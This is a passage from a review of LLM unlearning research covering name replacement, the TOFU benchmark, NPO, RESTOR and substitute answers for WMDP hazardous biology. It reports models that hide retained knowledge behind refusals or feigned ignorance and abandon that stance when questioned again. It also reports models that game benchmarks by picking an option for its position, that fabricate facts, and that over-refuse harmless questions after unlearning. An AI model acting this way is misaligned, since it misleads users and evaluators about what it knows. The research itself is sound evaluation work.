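A single replacement name gives a single guess, which depends on the name chosen. *Revisiting Who's Harry Potter* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) reworks the method to average over many names and gives a theoretical reason for doing so. It also has a narrower goal, which is to make a model forget one person while keeping the other knowledge in a document about that person. In one of its examples, the model should forget that the nineteenth-century German historian Wilhelm Wattenbach was born in Rantzau, in Holstein, but still know where Rantzau is.

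Their argument treats the facts of Wattenbach's life as a confounder, meaning a common cause that makes two things vary together. In "Wilhelm Wattenbach was born in 1819 in the town of Rantzau", his biography determines both the year in the input and the town in the output. To predict the town without using his biography, one can imagine that he had led many different lives and average the predictions across them. In one of those lives, he might have been born in New York in 1923. The formula is:

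p(Y | do(X = x)) = Σₑ p(Y | X = x, E = e) p(E = e)

Here X is the text so far, Y is the next token and E is the set of facts about the person. The notation do(X = x) means setting the text to x, so that it no longer provides evidence about which facts are true of the person. The sum runs over the possible sets of facts and weights each by its probability.

A language model has learned only Wattenbach's real biography, so Liu and colleagues approximate the imaginary ones by replacing his name with another, such as Paul Marston. They prompt the original model to complete a passage about Marston, then transfer any probability it gives to Marston's name back to Wattenbach's. They repeat this with 20 names, average the probabilities, and use KL divergence to train the model to match the average on Wattenbach's Wikipedia page. This time the estimate provides a probability for every token.

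Changing the name back prevents Harry from introducing himself as Jon. Without that step, a model trained with Donald Trump as the replacement for the French actress Dany Robin gave Trump's birth name when asked for hers.

Liu and colleagues tested the method on 100 real people with Wikipedia pages. They asked 476 questions about facts the model should forget, 1,826 about other subjects linked to those people's pages, and 493 about unrelated famous people. The table shows the results of making Llama 2 forget all 100 people at once. Each score is a percentage of the best result among eight methods, so 100 does not mean perfect performance.

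| Measure | Original method | Revised method, one name | Revised method, 20 names |
|---|---|---|---|
| Not revealing the forgotten facts | 75 | 94 | 88 |
| Answering other questions | 95 | 86 | 88 |
| Giving fluent, relevant responses | 93 | 99 | 100 |
| Admitting ignorance | 65 | 100 | 99 |

The revised method removed more of the target knowledge and made the model say it didn't know more often, but it also removed some other knowledge. Most of the gain didn't depend on averaging, since using one name gave similar results to using 20. The comparison may be somewhat unfair to the original method, because Liu and colleagues had to write their own version of it and left out the reinforced model.

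Averaging had a clearer effect when the model had to forget only two people. As the number of names increased, the model's answers contained fewer invented facts and its results varied less between runs. The one-name version described Benedetto Varchi, an Italian humanist, historian and poet, as a Swiss-Italian physician when asked about his professions, while the 20-name version replied that it could find no information about him. Different names lead to different false biographies, so averaging leaves each false fact with little probability. A reply that no information is available suits any unfamiliar name, which may be why it remains likely after averaging.

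However, admitting ignorance more often does not make the estimate more accurate. On a test with invented authors, the one-name version more closely resembled a model that had never seen the forget set. The number of names therefore partly determines whether the developer gets a model that admits ignorance or one that answers as if it had never seen the forget set.

### From names to mechanisms

Both methods need only plain text, so a developer could in principle run them on WMDP's biology papers, but published tests have mostly been on people and fiction. Gandikota and colleagues and *OBLIVIATE* (2025) each tested unlearning on both Harry Potter and WMDP, but included Eldan and Russinovich's method only in the Harry Potter comparison. *The Geometry of Ignorance* (2026) still uses a table of 83 replacement names to detect knowledge that a model has suppressed, and its unlearning targets are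 Harry Potter, Star Wars and William Shakespeare.

Eldan and Russinovich expected difficulties with non-fiction and textbooks because these texts have fewer unique names and phrases than the Harry Potter books and often convey ideas that may not depend on any particular wording.

To take a harmless example, a biology textbook might say that insulin lowers blood sugar by making muscle and fat cells take up glucose. If the developer replaces "insulin" with an invented word, the model can still infer the correct mechanism from "lowers blood sugar", and its prediction then contains the knowledge it was supposed to lack. If the replacement is glucagon, a real hormone that raises blood sugar, the sentence becomes false and the prediction may mix facts about both hormones. Replacing "blood sugar", "cells" and "glucose" as well might hide the mechanism, but it would leave little biology in the text,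 and training on the resulting predictions could damage the model's ordinary knowledge of all three.

Novels rarely cause this difficulty, because "Jon went to class" makes as much sense as "Harry went to class". Some biological facts also involve arbitrary labels, such as which chromosome a named gene is on, and name replacement might work for those. It seems much less suitable for laboratory procedures, where the important information may be a temperature, a quantity or the order of the steps.

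Liu and colleagues faced a mild form of the problem with book titles. Readers can infer something about the contents of an invented book called *Shale Stories* from its title, so they replaced it with titles of similar meaning, such as *Slate Tales*, to preserve that inference. Many technical terms are also descriptive, and a replacement that keeps the description may also keep some of the knowledge the developer wants to remove.

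Their theory also assumes that the model's knowledge of other subjects stays fixed while the facts about the target vary. This is reasonable for a minor historian, since Rantzau would be in Holstein wherever Wattenbach was born. Liu and colleagues also give a biological example, which they did not test, where the model forgets botulinum toxin but still knows that acetylcholine is a chemical that carries signals between nerves and muscles. The assumption is less plausible here because the way a toxin acts depends on how the body works. Liu and colleagues excluded very famous people from their own test, reasoning that knowledge about them is connected to too many other things to remove without damaging the model, and much of biology is at least as interconnected.

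The replacements would also have to agree with each other across thousands of papers, and Ye and colleagues name Eldan and Russinovich's method among those that can produce conflicting substitutes. In Ye and colleagues' experiments with false biographies of public figures, a model trained on text with no consistency checks still correctly answered 48.8% of questions about the people it was meant to forget. Making 90% of the training text consistent did not lower this figure, but making all of it consistent lowered it to 37.6%. They could check facts such as birthplaces and schools against a fixed list, but they consider checking open-ended text a major unsolved problem.

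Finally, both constructions depend on a model that already has the knowledge. GPT-4 knew the Harry Potter books when it compiled the dictionary, although Eldan and Russinovich's early experiments suggest that a model can pick out distinctive terms in an unfamiliar text. The reinforced model is harder to avoid. For hazardous biology, a developer would have to train a copy that knows the dangerous material better than the original, and keep it secure while using it to calculate the targets.

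## Fictitious authors: a test in which the ignorant model can be trained

Nobody can check what Llama 2 would say if it had never read the Harry Potter books, because no such model exists. In *TOFU*, Maini, Feng and colleagues (2024) avoided this problem by inventing the knowledge to be forgotten. Their benchmark, the Task of Fictitious Unlearning, consists of 4,000 questions and answers about 200 authors who don't exist. A language model can't have read about these authors in its original training, so researchers can teach it about only some of them and see how it answers questions about the rest.

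### Two models that differ by a few authors

GPT-4 wrote the biographies. In a trial run, it gave most authors a birth year in the 1970s and kept using words such as "echoes" and "whispers" in book titles. To keep such patterns from language models' original training out of the invented facts, Maini and colleagues fixed details such as each author's birthplace, birth year, genre and parents' occupations in advance. GPT-4 then wrote 20 questions and answers per author.

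The benchmark uses two copies of a model. One is fine-tuned on all 200 authors and then has to unlearn some of them. The other, the retrained model, is fine-tuned only on the authors to be kept. The benchmark has three versions, in which the model must forget 2, 10 or 20 authors. Retraining takes little compute here because it repeats only the short fine-tuning and not the original training.

The retrained model could supply the counterfactual pairs that unlearning usually lacks. For any question about a forgotten author, the desired response is whatever the retrained model outputs, including the probabilities needed for KL divergence. A developer who had such a model would not need to train another to imitate it, so it serves as a standard for judging methods that must work without it.

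### Forget quality

The comparison between the two models starts with a number called the truth ratio. For each question, GPT-4 wrote a paraphrase of the correct answer and five wrong answers in similar wording. When the question is which genre the invented author Carmen Montenegro writes in, the paraphrase names historical fiction and one wrong answer names romance. The ratio is:

truth ratio = average probability of the wrong answers ÷ probability of the paraphrased correct answer

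The ratio uses probabilities adjusted for the length of each answer. If a model assigns the correct answer a probability of 0.8 and the wrong answers an average of 0.2, the ratio is 0.25. If the two probabilities are equal, the ratio is 1.

Maini and colleagues calculate this ratio for every forget-set question, once with the unlearned model and once with the retrained one. They then compare the two sets of ratios with a Kolmogorov-Smirnov test, which measures the largest gap between the shares of each set that fall below the same value. For example, if 60% of the unlearned model's ratios were below 0.5, compared with 35% of the retrained model's, the gap at that value would be 0.25. The forget quality is the test's p-value, the probability that the largest gap would be at least this big if both sets came from the same distribution.

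A forget quality close to 1 means that the test can't distinguish the unlearned model from the retrained one. A value close to 0 means that it easily can, so the unlearning has failed. Researchers usually treat anything above 0.05 as meaningful forgetting. A low value can result from too little forgetting or from too much, because the test can also distinguish the models when the unlearned one assigns the correct answer a lower probability than the retrained one does.

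The score is a p-value, and it depends heavily on the number of questions. It is roughly 2 × exp(−*nD*²), where *n* is the number of questions and *D* is the largest gap. A gap of 0.25 gives 0.16 when the model must forget two authors (40 questions) but about 3 × 10⁻¹¹ when it must forget 20 (400 questions). In the tests by Maini and colleagues, a Llama 2 model that had forgotten nothing scored 5 × 10⁻⁴ on the two-author version and 10⁻¹⁹ on the 20-author version. Scores from different versions are therefore not comparable, and a high score on the smallest version is weak evidence of success.

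Maini and colleagues also compared retrained models with a Llama 2 model that had learned about none of the 200 authors. Neither kind of model had been trained on the forget set, but the p-value was only 0.003 for the 20-author version and 0.03 for the 10-author version. Maini and colleagues describe these values as high, although both are below 0.05. The retrained models had been trained on 180 or 190 other biographies in the same style, which probably affected their guesses about the missing ones. Models that lack the same facts can therefore behave measurably differently, depending on what else they have learned.

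### Scores from 2024 to 2026

The original paper tested four simple methods: gradient ascent, two variants that also train on the retain set, and fine-tuning on "I don't know" answers. None reached a forget quality of 0.05 on the two-author version. With more authors to forget, some methods scored high, but only by making the model unusable. After training with one of these methods, Llama 2 answered a question about an author's future plans with a few sensible words followed by "running running running".

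Unlearning did the most damage to knowledge close to the forget set. After Llama 2 unlearned 10 invented authors with one of the variants, its answers got much worse on the remaining invented authors, less so on real authors, and hardly at all on general facts. RMU's losses in virology follow a similar pattern.

Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *Negative Preference Optimization*, traced much of the damage to the fact that gradient ascent keeps pushing an answer's probability down after the model has stopped giving that answer. Their method, NPO, multiplies each push by a weight:

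weight = 2*p*^β ÷ (*p*^β + *p*₀^β)

Here *p* is the current probability of the answer, *p*₀ is its probability before unlearning, and β is a constant. The weight starts at 1 and shrinks as the answer becomes less likely. With β set to 1, the weight is 0.2 once the probability has fallen to a ninth of its original value. NPO with an added retain term was the only method compared that exceeded 0.05 on the 20-author version while largely preserving the model's other abilities.

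In *Stable Forgetting*, Garg, Saratchandran and colleagues (2025) report much higher scores. They found that gradient ascent makes some parameters grow without limit, and they prevented this by passing the changes through a sine function, whose output stays between −1 and 1. The table shows results for Phi-1.5, a small open model, on the 20-author version. Utility is a score from 0 to 1 for performance on everything the model should still know. The last column measures how much of the true answers' wording about forgotten authors appears in the model's answers, where 1 is a complete match.

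| Model | Forget quality | Utility | Overlap with true answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before unlearning | 10⁻¹⁷ | 0.52 | 0.93 |
| Retrained | 1 | 0.52 | 0.43 |
| Gradient ascent | 2 × 10⁻¹³ | 0.00 | 0.01 |
| NPO | 3 × 10⁻⁵ | 0.37 | 0.45 |
| Garg and colleagues | 0.94 | 0.52 | 0.22 |

The problem looks nearly solved in the first two columns, but less so in the last. The retrained model has an overlap of 0.43 even though it was never trained on these authors, presumably because a wrong answer that repeats the author's name and the question's phrasing shares many words with the right one. The model unlearned by Garg and colleagues has about half that overlap, so its answers differ from the retrained model's in a way that forget quality doesn't reflect.

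TOFU is still widely used, but some researchers have moved away from its original score, forget quality. *Revisiting the Past* (2025) reports it only in an appendix because it proved so sensitive. *Forget What Matters, Keep the Rest* (2026) still uses it as a main result, while *UnlearningSoup* (2026) combines several other measures of forgetting.

### What the retrained model answers

Forget quality depends on the probabilities a model assigns to answers that GPT-4 wrote in advance, and a model can match the retrained model on those probabilities while writing quite different answers of its own. Cho, Hwang and colleagues (2025), in *Reference-Specific Unlearning Metrics Can Hide the Truth*, therefore compared the answers that the models themselves produce. They retrained the model three times, varying only the random elements of training, and asked each resulting model what the father of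 the invented author Hsiao Yun-Hwa did for a living. In the forget set, he is a civil engineer.

The ten most likely answers from one of these models were all plausible occupations, including videographer, dermatologist, dietitian and accountant, but none was correct or an admission of ignorance. Cho and colleagues emphasise that the three models favoured similar answers, and all three gave "a respected dermatologist in Taipei" a probability between about 15% and 41%. But the probability of "a professional videographer" ranged from about 30% in one model to 0.2% in another.

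Cho and colleagues then measured how far models produced by five unlearning methods were from this behaviour. They sampled 100 answers per question from each model and estimated the KL divergence between the unlearned and retrained models in both directions. No method produced a model as close to a retrained model as two retrained models were to each other. Gradient ascent moved the model further from the retrained models as training continued.

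One of the five, Inverted Hinge Loss, had near-perfect forget quality and good utility on the 20-author version. But when asked about Hsiao Yun-Hwa's father, the resulting model repeated the word "the". Maini and colleagues had foreseen that a model producing gibberish could score high on forget quality, but they expected to detect such models by their low utility. This model's utility stayed good because it failed only on the forgotten authors.

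### The Chilean novelist

Easley and Farquhar found that a model can score far above chance on TOFU's multiple-choice questions without having learned about its fictitious authors. Chance-level accuracy may seem a simpler target, but it is the wrong one for this test. Google's open model Gemma 2 9B answered more than 63% of the questions correctly before they taught it anything about the authors. Chance would be about 17% if every question had six options, like the example they print.

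That example is the question about a novelist's Chilean background. The novelist is Carmen Montenegro again, and the options are, in brief:

- elements of Italian Renaissance art
- Japanese gardens and Zen
- Chile's history and culture
- ancient Egyptian mythology
- Russian folklore and Siberian landscapes
- survival in the Australian Outback

The full wording makes the correct answer even easier to guess than the single Chilean option does, because the wrong options contain words that mark them as wrong. One includes the phrase "incorrect and unrelated" about its own content, and others contain words such as "mistakenly" and "erroneously".

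Suppose a test has 100 questions with six options each, and the wording gives away the answers to 56. An ignorant model gets those 56 right and guesses about 7 of the other 44, scoring about 63. If an unlearned model scores 17, which is about chance, it has lost about 46 correct answers that required no knowledge of the authors. It may have become worse at reading, or it may have learned to avoid the right answer, which it can do reliably only if it still recognises that answer. In either case, the chance score shows that the model behaves differently from an ignorant one.

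On the questions that Easley and Farquhar kept, LIRA brought the score close to chance. Chance is a reasonable target for a test without guessable questions, but on an unfiltered test the target should be the retrained model's score. The untaught Gemma's score only approximates this, because a model trained on 180 similar biographies may guess better or worse.

A score that is too low can also reveal what a developer removed. Cho and colleagues observed this in image generators that had unlearned the style of Van Gogh. Models retrained on fine-tuning data without his style drew pictures in some other recognisable style when prompted for his. Two of the unlearning methods instead produced pictures with no particular style, so an outsider could work out which painter the developer had targeted.

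### Recovering what the model knew before

The model knew nothing about an invented author before it was trained on text about them, so unlearning has no earlier knowledge to restore. But unwanted text can displace correct knowledge, and then the ignorant model, which never saw that text, gives the correct answer. In *RESTOR*, Rezaei, Chandu and colleagues (2025) argue that unlearning should restore that knowledge, so that the model knows what it would have known without the unwanted text.

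They started with Llama 3 8B, which correctly answered 65% of questions on 1,051 facts about 50 famous people. They then trained it on 3,000 passages containing false statements, for example that Nelson Mandela was born in the United States. In most of their experiments, the passages also contained true statements about other subjects. Accuracy fell to between 44% and 51%, depending on how much of this true material they included. The unlearning methods received the false passages and some general web text, but no corrections. The original Llama 3 served as the ignorant model.

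NPO raised accuracy to between 63% and 65%, almost the original level, while gradient ascent lowered it further, to between 33% and 42%. In one version of the experiment, Rezaei and colleagues looked at the questions that the original model had answered correctly and the misinformed model had not. NPO restored the right answer to 73% of them and gradient ascent to 21%. For another 66%, gradient ascent replaced the false answer with a different wrong one. A test that checked only whether the false statements were gone would count both the right answers and the new wrong ones as successes.

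The recovery is surprising because nobody gave the model the correct facts again, so it must have retained them despite learning the false ones. This is encouraging for repairing misinformation, but it also suggests that training a model on false answers about hazardous biology might hide the real knowledge without removing it.

Recovery worked best for facts that the original model knew well, such as citizenship, and often failed for awards and causes of death. It also failed when the misinformation was more diffuse. In another experiment, Rezaei and colleagues replaced common names in Wikipedia passages with the names of five of the famous people, so that Mandela might replace someone called John. Accuracy on those five people fell from 67% to 31%, and none of the methods raised it above 33%.

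### From authors to biology

Both benchmarks have an ignorant model because the researchers add the unwanted material to a finished model that lacks it. Maini and colleagues acknowledge that TOFU covers only knowledge acquired in fine-tuning. A large model learns biology throughout its original training, mixed with everything else, so there is no earlier version to return to. Unless a developer has trained a separate model on filtered data, there is no ignorant model to compare against, and nobody can calculate forget quality or the distance that Cho and colleagues measured.

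Without a twin, the right score on a biology test is also unknown. A model that had never read the hazardous papers could still use general biology to rule out some of the wrong options in WMDP, so it might score well above the 25% expected from random guessing. Easley and Farquhar used an untaught model to identify and remove guessable questions from TOFU. No such model is available for virology, so a person would have to judge which questions depend on hazardous knowledge and which on an ordinary education.

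The forget set is also far easier to define for invented authors. A model's only information about Hsiao Yun-Hwa comes from 20 questions and answers, and her father's occupation can't be inferred from general knowledge. Facts about a virus are spread over many documents, and it may be possible to infer them from other facts. Maini and colleagues divide real unlearning into finding the data to forget and removing its influence, and their benchmark tests only the removal. They add that finding the right retain set is just as hard.

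TOFU separates what to forget from what to keep by author, so the border is arbitrary but undisputed. In biology the border is disputed, because the same facts can help both a student and someone with bad intentions. RESTOR's border is as clear as TOFU's because its false statements contradict known facts, but hazardous biology can't be identified that way, since it is dangerous because it is true.

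Biology may be easier to unlearn than invented authors in one respect. Easley and Farquhar point out that nothing distinguishes the 20 authors to be forgotten from the other 180, so a method has to memorise their names, whereas hazardous subjects share something that a model may already represent. They suggest that TOFU suits RMU, which can learn to recognise particular names, and may be close to the worst case for LIRA. A method's rank on TOFU is therefore a poor guide to its rank on biology.

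## Refusals, "I don't know" and false facts as substitute answers

Without a model that lacks the hazardous knowledge to copy, a developer can still choose what an unlearned model should say about the subject, usually a refusal, "I don't know" or a false fact. Any of these can make unlearning look successful when it isn't, because a model may learn to give the chosen answer while keeping the knowledge. A model may also lose the knowledge and then make up an answer.

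### Fixing the reply or leaving it open

Targeted methods train the model to give a reply chosen in advance, while untargeted ones such as gradient ascent and NPO don't specify a reply. Yuan and colleagues suggest a new aim for untargeted methods because nobody can predict how a model retrained without the data to be forgotten would answer.

They propose imitating a randomly initialised model instead, which is untrained and gives every token about the same probability. With a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, the target probability for each is 1/32,000, and training minimises the KL divergence between the model's predictions and this uniform distribution. This method, called maximum entropy, provides target probabilities for any forget set without anyone having to write them. However, it imitates a model with no knowledge rather than one that lacks only some biology, so if the training fully succeeded,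 the model would answer forget-set questions with random tokens.

The simplest targeted method fine-tunes the model on forget-set questions paired with stock replies such as "I don't know". Questions about a person the model should forget look much like questions about anyone else, so the model tends to start answering "I don't know" about everyone. The usual retain term doesn't prevent this, because it rewards the correct answer to a retained question but doesn't penalise "I don't know".

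Yuan and colleagues replace that term with one they call answer preservation. For each retained question, it compares the probability of a stock reply with that of the correct answer:

loss = (1/β) × log(1 + (*p*_stock ÷ *p*_correct)^β)

With the constant β set to 1, the loss is 0.12 if the correct answer has a probability of 0.8 and the stock reply 0.1. It rises to 0.69 if both have a probability of 0.4. Training can reduce the loss by making the stock reply less likely, the correct answer more likely, or both.

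They tested these methods by making Llama 3 8B forget 20 real people. In the table, the first two scores run from 0 to 1, and higher is better. TriviaQA is a test of general trivia.

| Method | Forgetting the 20 people | Answering about other people | TriviaQA (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before unlearning | 0.30 | 0.61 | 51.1 |
| "I don't know", usual retain term | 0.82 | 0.00 | 24.8 |
| "I don't know", answer preservation | 0.82 | 0.53 | 33.6 |
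| Maximum entropy | 0.93 | 0.49 | 48.5 |

With answer preservation, the model kept most of its ability to answer questions about other people, but its trivia score still fell by about a third. The method also needs enough retained examples. When Yuan and colleagues unlearned TOFU's fictitious authors in nine successive batches, until only a tenth remained, the model's overall utility dropped to nearly zero. Adding unrelated general instructions to the retain set largely prevented the drop.

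### Criteria for an honest reply

Gu and colleagues judge substitute answers by their honesty, which has two parts. Self-knowledge means recognising what the model does and doesn't know, and self-expression means stating this consistently. On retained subjects, an honestly unlearned model should keep both its abilities and its honesty. On the forget set, they count a reply as dishonest if the model does any of the following:

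- confidently reconstructs the forgotten knowledge
- invents an explanation or a substitute fact
- declines or admits uncertainty at first, but abandons that position when the user rephrases the question or mildly presses the point.

The rule against invention excludes Eldan and Russinovich's generic predictions and all training on false facts. It would also exclude most answers from TOFU's retrained model, which tends to make up plausible facts, so a perfect imitation of that model would usually count as dishonest under this rule.

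Gu and colleagues applied the criteria to nine methods in three groups:

| Group | Methods | Effect of training on the forget set |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal | "I don't know" with answer preservation | Makes a stock reply more likely |
| Randomisation | RMU; BLUR, a variant of RMU; maximum entropy | Scrambles representations or predictions |
| Gradient ascent | Gradient ascent; NPO; SimNPO, a simpler NPO; two versions with an added optimisation technique | Makes the original text less likely |

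### Making questions from biomedical papers

The refusal method needs questions with replies, but WMDP's biology forget set consists of papers. Gu and colleagues gave Qwen3-32B, an open language model, a short extract from each paper, usually the abstract, and asked it to write multiple-choice questions that could test knowledge of biological weapons. They aimed for about 10,000 questions, an average of two per extract. They then paired each question with one of ten stock replies.

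This is an easy way to produce thousands of pairs, but the benign answers express a policy of refusal rather than a lack of knowledge. The stock replies that Gu and colleagues quote say that the model cannot provide information about biological weapons or discuss them. A model trained on these replies learns to refuse, even though the criteria call for an honest admission of ignorance.

The questions may also vary in quality. The prompt calls for weapons-related questions about whatever the extract contains, and the automatic checks test the output's format, not whether a question is accurate or hazardous. The procedure also creates new sensitive material, and Gu and colleagues plan to restrict access to it.

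### What the models said when asked

For the main test, Gu and colleagues gave each model about 1,200 WMDP biology questions without answer options. A program searched the replies for phrases such as "I don't know" or "unable to answer". If the model declined, the researchers asked whether it was really sure it didn't know. The table shows results for Zephyr-7B, including combinations of methods.

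| Method | Declined at first (%) | Declined both times (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Before unlearning | 1.9 | 1.5 |
| RMU | 1.4 | 0.2 |
| BLUR | 8.8 | 6.6 |
| Maximum entropy | 3.6 | 3.1 |
| RMU, then "I don't know" training | 63.4 | 26.2 |
| RMU, then ReVa | 60.9 | 45.4 |
| BLUR, then ReVa | 64.3 | 63.0 |

Gu and colleagues rate RMU as the best of the nine methods overall, because it removed the target knowledge with little loss of general ability. But after unlearning, the model declined even fewer questions than before. When asked about the painkiller Vioxx, which the researchers had made it forget, it invented a description. A reader who doesn't know the subject may not realize that such an answer is false.

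Training on refusals alone had nearly the opposite result. On a second model, with 8 billion parameters, it lowered WMDP biology accuracy only from 71.1% to 70.7%. The model declined 15% of the open questions but dropped about two thirds of those refusals when asked again. Applying the same kind of training after RMU avoids the problem of retained knowledge, since RMU has already removed it, but fewer than half of the refusals survived one follow-up question.

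Gradient ascent gave a more misleading result, because after NPO the second model chose "I don't know" for its position as the last option, not for its meaning. Gu and colleagues added the sentence as a fifth option to the multiple-choice questions, and the model chose it 71.0% of the time. When they replaced it with an irrelevant sentence about liking the weather in California, the model chose that 71.1% of the time. In a further test with the options shuffled, the rates for the two sentences fell to 19.2% and 17.7%, close to the 20% expected by chance.

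Gu and colleagues' method, ReVa, takes its training target from questions the model can't answer. They wrote 20 of these, such as how many neurons a particular John Smith has in his brain, and instructed an RMU-treated model to admit uncertainty. They then averaged the model's representations from just before it began each reply. Training moves the representations of forget-set papers towards this average instead of towards RMU's random vector.

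This method comes close to supplying the missing half of a counterfactual pair, because its target is the model's own internal state when given something unknown. However, it worked only after another method, RMU, had removed the knowledge. Without RMU, accuracy stayed at 64.7% and the model declined only 2.4% of the questions. The refusal rate also fell during longer questioning, from 64.0% in the first round to 25.5% in the fifth.

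### Declining and not knowing

A program that searches for phrases counts "I can't discuss that" and "I don't know" as the same result, but a model may reply harmlessly either because its safety training worked or because it lacks the knowledge to comply. Jiang, Ma and colleagues (2025) tried to separate these two cases in *SoSBENCH*, a benchmark of 3,000 harmful requests in six scientific fields, including biology and chemistry.

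To estimate how many of the safe replies came from safety training and how many from ignorance, Jiang and colleagues asked five models whether they could answer harmless questions about the scientific terms in the requests. In most cases where a model had replied safely, it answered yes. They conclude that most of the safe replies came from safety training and only a small part from ignorance. The evidence is weak because it relies on the models' own reports of what they know. A model might also be able to answer harmless questions about a substance without being able to carry out the harmful request.

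The benchmark also shows that two tests can rate the same unlearned model very differently. RMU had brought Zephyr-7B's score on WMDP biology close to chance, yet the model still gave unacceptable responses to 87.0% of the biology requests, compared with 93.0% before RMU. For Mixtral-8x7B, the figure fell from 79.2% to 57.2%. Some of the remaining unacceptable responses may contain real hazardous knowledge that WMDP doesn't cover. But the language model that graded the responses was instructed to treat direct compliance as a violation even when the content is only partly correct. A model that has lost the knowledge can therefore fail the test by confidently making up a procedure, and a model that still has it will pass if it refuses.

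### Combining removal with refusal

Refusal training leaves knowledge in place, and removing the knowledge doesn't control what the model says instead, so some developers use both. In *From Theft to Bomb-Making*, Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2024) trained models on 100 harmful requests, each with a harmful response and a refusal. Their method, Safe Unlearning, makes the harmful response less likely, as NPO does, makes the refusal more likely, and trains on ordinary conversations to preserve other abilities.

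They then tested the models on 100 different harmful requests. Mistral-7B originally gave harmful responses to 67% of them. Fine-tuning on refusals alone reduced this to 34%, while Safe Unlearning reduced it to 1%. RMU and circuit breakers reached 2% and 0% without any refusals in their losses, so the protection seems to spread mainly because training suppresses harmful responses. Zhang, Yang and colleagues suggest it spreads because the model represents different harmful responses similarly and because many share phrases and steps.

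The suppression seemed to remove little related harmless knowledge. The researchers wrote 100 benign questions close to the unlearned material. For example, they asked a model that had unlearned how to steal card details how cash machines protect against fraud. Llama 3.1 8B still gave useful answers to 97% of these questions and Mistral-7B to 99%. But on 250 other harmless questions, worded to resemble harmful ones, Llama's refusal rate rose from 4.0% to 29.6% and Mistral's from 2.8% to 7.2%. Llama apparently kept the knowledge but often refused to give it when a question sounded harmful. Neither test shows what would happen with virology, where the boundary between harmful and harmless knowledge is much less clear than for theft.

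Yang, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Distinguishable Deletion*, make the refusal a separate step that takes place after the model has produced an answer. They first train the model so that forgotten and retained subjects produce different values of a quantity called free energy, calculated from the logits at each token:

energy = −log(sum of *e*^logit over all tokens)

In a vocabulary of only two tokens, logits of 10 and 2 would give an energy of about −10, and logits of 1 and 1 would give about −1.7. Yang and colleagues interpret energy as a sign of whether the model has a definite answer, with low energy meaning that it does. Training raises the energy on the forget set above one limit and keeps it below another on the retain set. When the model answers a question, the software averages the highest energies in the answer, and if the average exceeds a threshold, it replaces the answer with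 a refusal.

Higher energy alone doesn't prove that knowledge is missing, because subtracting the same number from every logit raises the energy without changing any probability. The multiple-choice scores are better evidence. The new method lowered Zephyr-7B's accuracy on WMDP biology from 64.6% to 25.7% and its MMLU score from 58.5% to 52.6%. In the same experiment, RMU lowered biology to 25.6% and MMLU to 49.4%, so the new method kept somewhat more general knowledge.

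On TOFU, the threshold identified every question about the forgotten authors. The WMDP results don't show how often it would wrongly block an ordinary biology question. The refusal also depends on software that checks the model's output, so a developer who releases the model's parameters can't ensure that others will keep the check.

### Training on false facts

In *MEOW*, Gu, Huang and colleagues (2024) argue against both refusals and "I don't know". They want an unlearned model to give wrong but understandable answers, because they think empty or stock replies would greatly harm the experience of using a general chatbot. They also point out that "I don't know" imitates TOFU's retrained model poorly. In their comparison, training Llama 2 to prefer "I don't know" gave a forget quality of 0.00 on both the 10-author and 20-author versions of TOFU and reduced the model's utility almost to zero.

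Their method has another language model write several false answers to each forget-set question, then estimates how strongly the model being trained already remembers each one. It gives that model the question with progressively longer beginnings of the false answer and measures how many of the remaining words the model produces. The developer keeps the answers with the highest or lowest scores and fine-tunes the model on them with cross-entropy. The method needs no retain set. On the 10-author version, Llama 2 reached a forget quality of 0.87 and its utility fell from 0.62 to 0.52. On the 20-author version, its forget quality was 0.63 and its utility was 0.51.

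The false answers may contradict one another, and *MEOW* relies on this, on the assumption that exposure to several conflicting claims will make a model less certain of the original fact. Ye and colleagues instead treat contradictions as a source of damage. In nearly half of the pairs of false passages they examined, the two passages pushed the model's parameters in conflicting directions, compared with fewer than 10% of pairs of true passages.

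They also measured how much accuracy a model loses on retained questions when it is trained to forget real public figures using different substitute answers. Their retain cost is the fall in accuracy on retained questions divided by the fall on forgotten ones, so a value of 1 means the model lost the same amount of accuracy on both.

| Substitute answer | Method | Cost, Llama 3 8B | Cost, Mistral-7B |
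|---|---|---|---|
| None | Gradient ascent | 0.28 | 0.45 |
| None | NPO | 0.33 | 0.51 |
| Refusal | Fine-tuning | 0.44 | 0.50 |
| Refusal | Preference training | 0.54 | 0.58 |
| False facts | Fine-tuning | 1.30 | 1.60 |
| False facts | Preference training | 0.92 | 0.91 |
| False facts | AltPO, which trains on alternative answers | 0.61 | 0.71 |

False facts harmed both models the most, although AltPO did only slightly more harm than the more harmful refusal method. Ye and colleagues also observed more fabrication on subjects outside the forget set. They attribute this to the training, which rewards the model for making false statements. *MEOW* acknowledges a similar risk of increased hallucination.

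For hazardous biology, there is still an argument for accepting these drawbacks. An attacker who gets a refusal or an admission of ignorance knows to look elsewhere, whereas one who gets a convincing but wrong procedure might waste time and materials on it. False text is also easy to train on, because a developer can feed it to the model as ordinary documents.

But a student, doctor or safety officer who asks about the same subject would get the same false information, and a mistake about a pathogen or toxin could injure someone. A careful attacker could check the answer against published papers. The model may also retain the true knowledge, as it did in Rezaei and colleagues' experiment.

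### Which substitute serves which purpose

For a public chatbot, a refusal is probably the most suitable reply to a clearly dangerous request, because it gives the attacker nothing and doesn't mislead other users about the science. It is less suitable for ambiguous questions, because a student who is refused learns neither the answer nor whether the model has it. A developer who also wants protection when refusals fail has to remove the hazardous knowledge first.

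"I don't know" suits privacy requests and settings where users rely on the model to report its own limits, provided it is true. If the model still has the knowledge, the reply is safe but dishonest. False answers are a particularly bad choice for privacy. Yuan and colleagues note that other people may believe and repeat them, which could force the person they describe to reveal the real facts to correct them.

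Plausible wrong answers are appropriate when the developer wants to match a retrained model or hide which subject was removed. They are often dishonest, and they are not necessarily safe, because a model trained without the hazardous papers might still infer a correct and dangerous answer. They are also the hardest of the three to get right because, unlike refusals and admissions of ignorance, they require the developer to know what an ignorant model would say.

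## Asking a model to pretend it does not know

A developer who needs ignorant answers could ask the model for them. Chatbots readily play roles, so one might also be able to play a model that has never studied virology. The developer would put an instruction to play this role before each forget-set question, record the replies, and train the model to give the same replies without the instruction. This would take little work and would supply a probability for every token, as KL divergence requires. *Guardrail Baselines for Unlearning in LLMs* (Thaker, Maurya and colleagues, 2024) suggests using prompts to generate fine-tuning examples in this way, and ELM uses a prompt that describes a novice.

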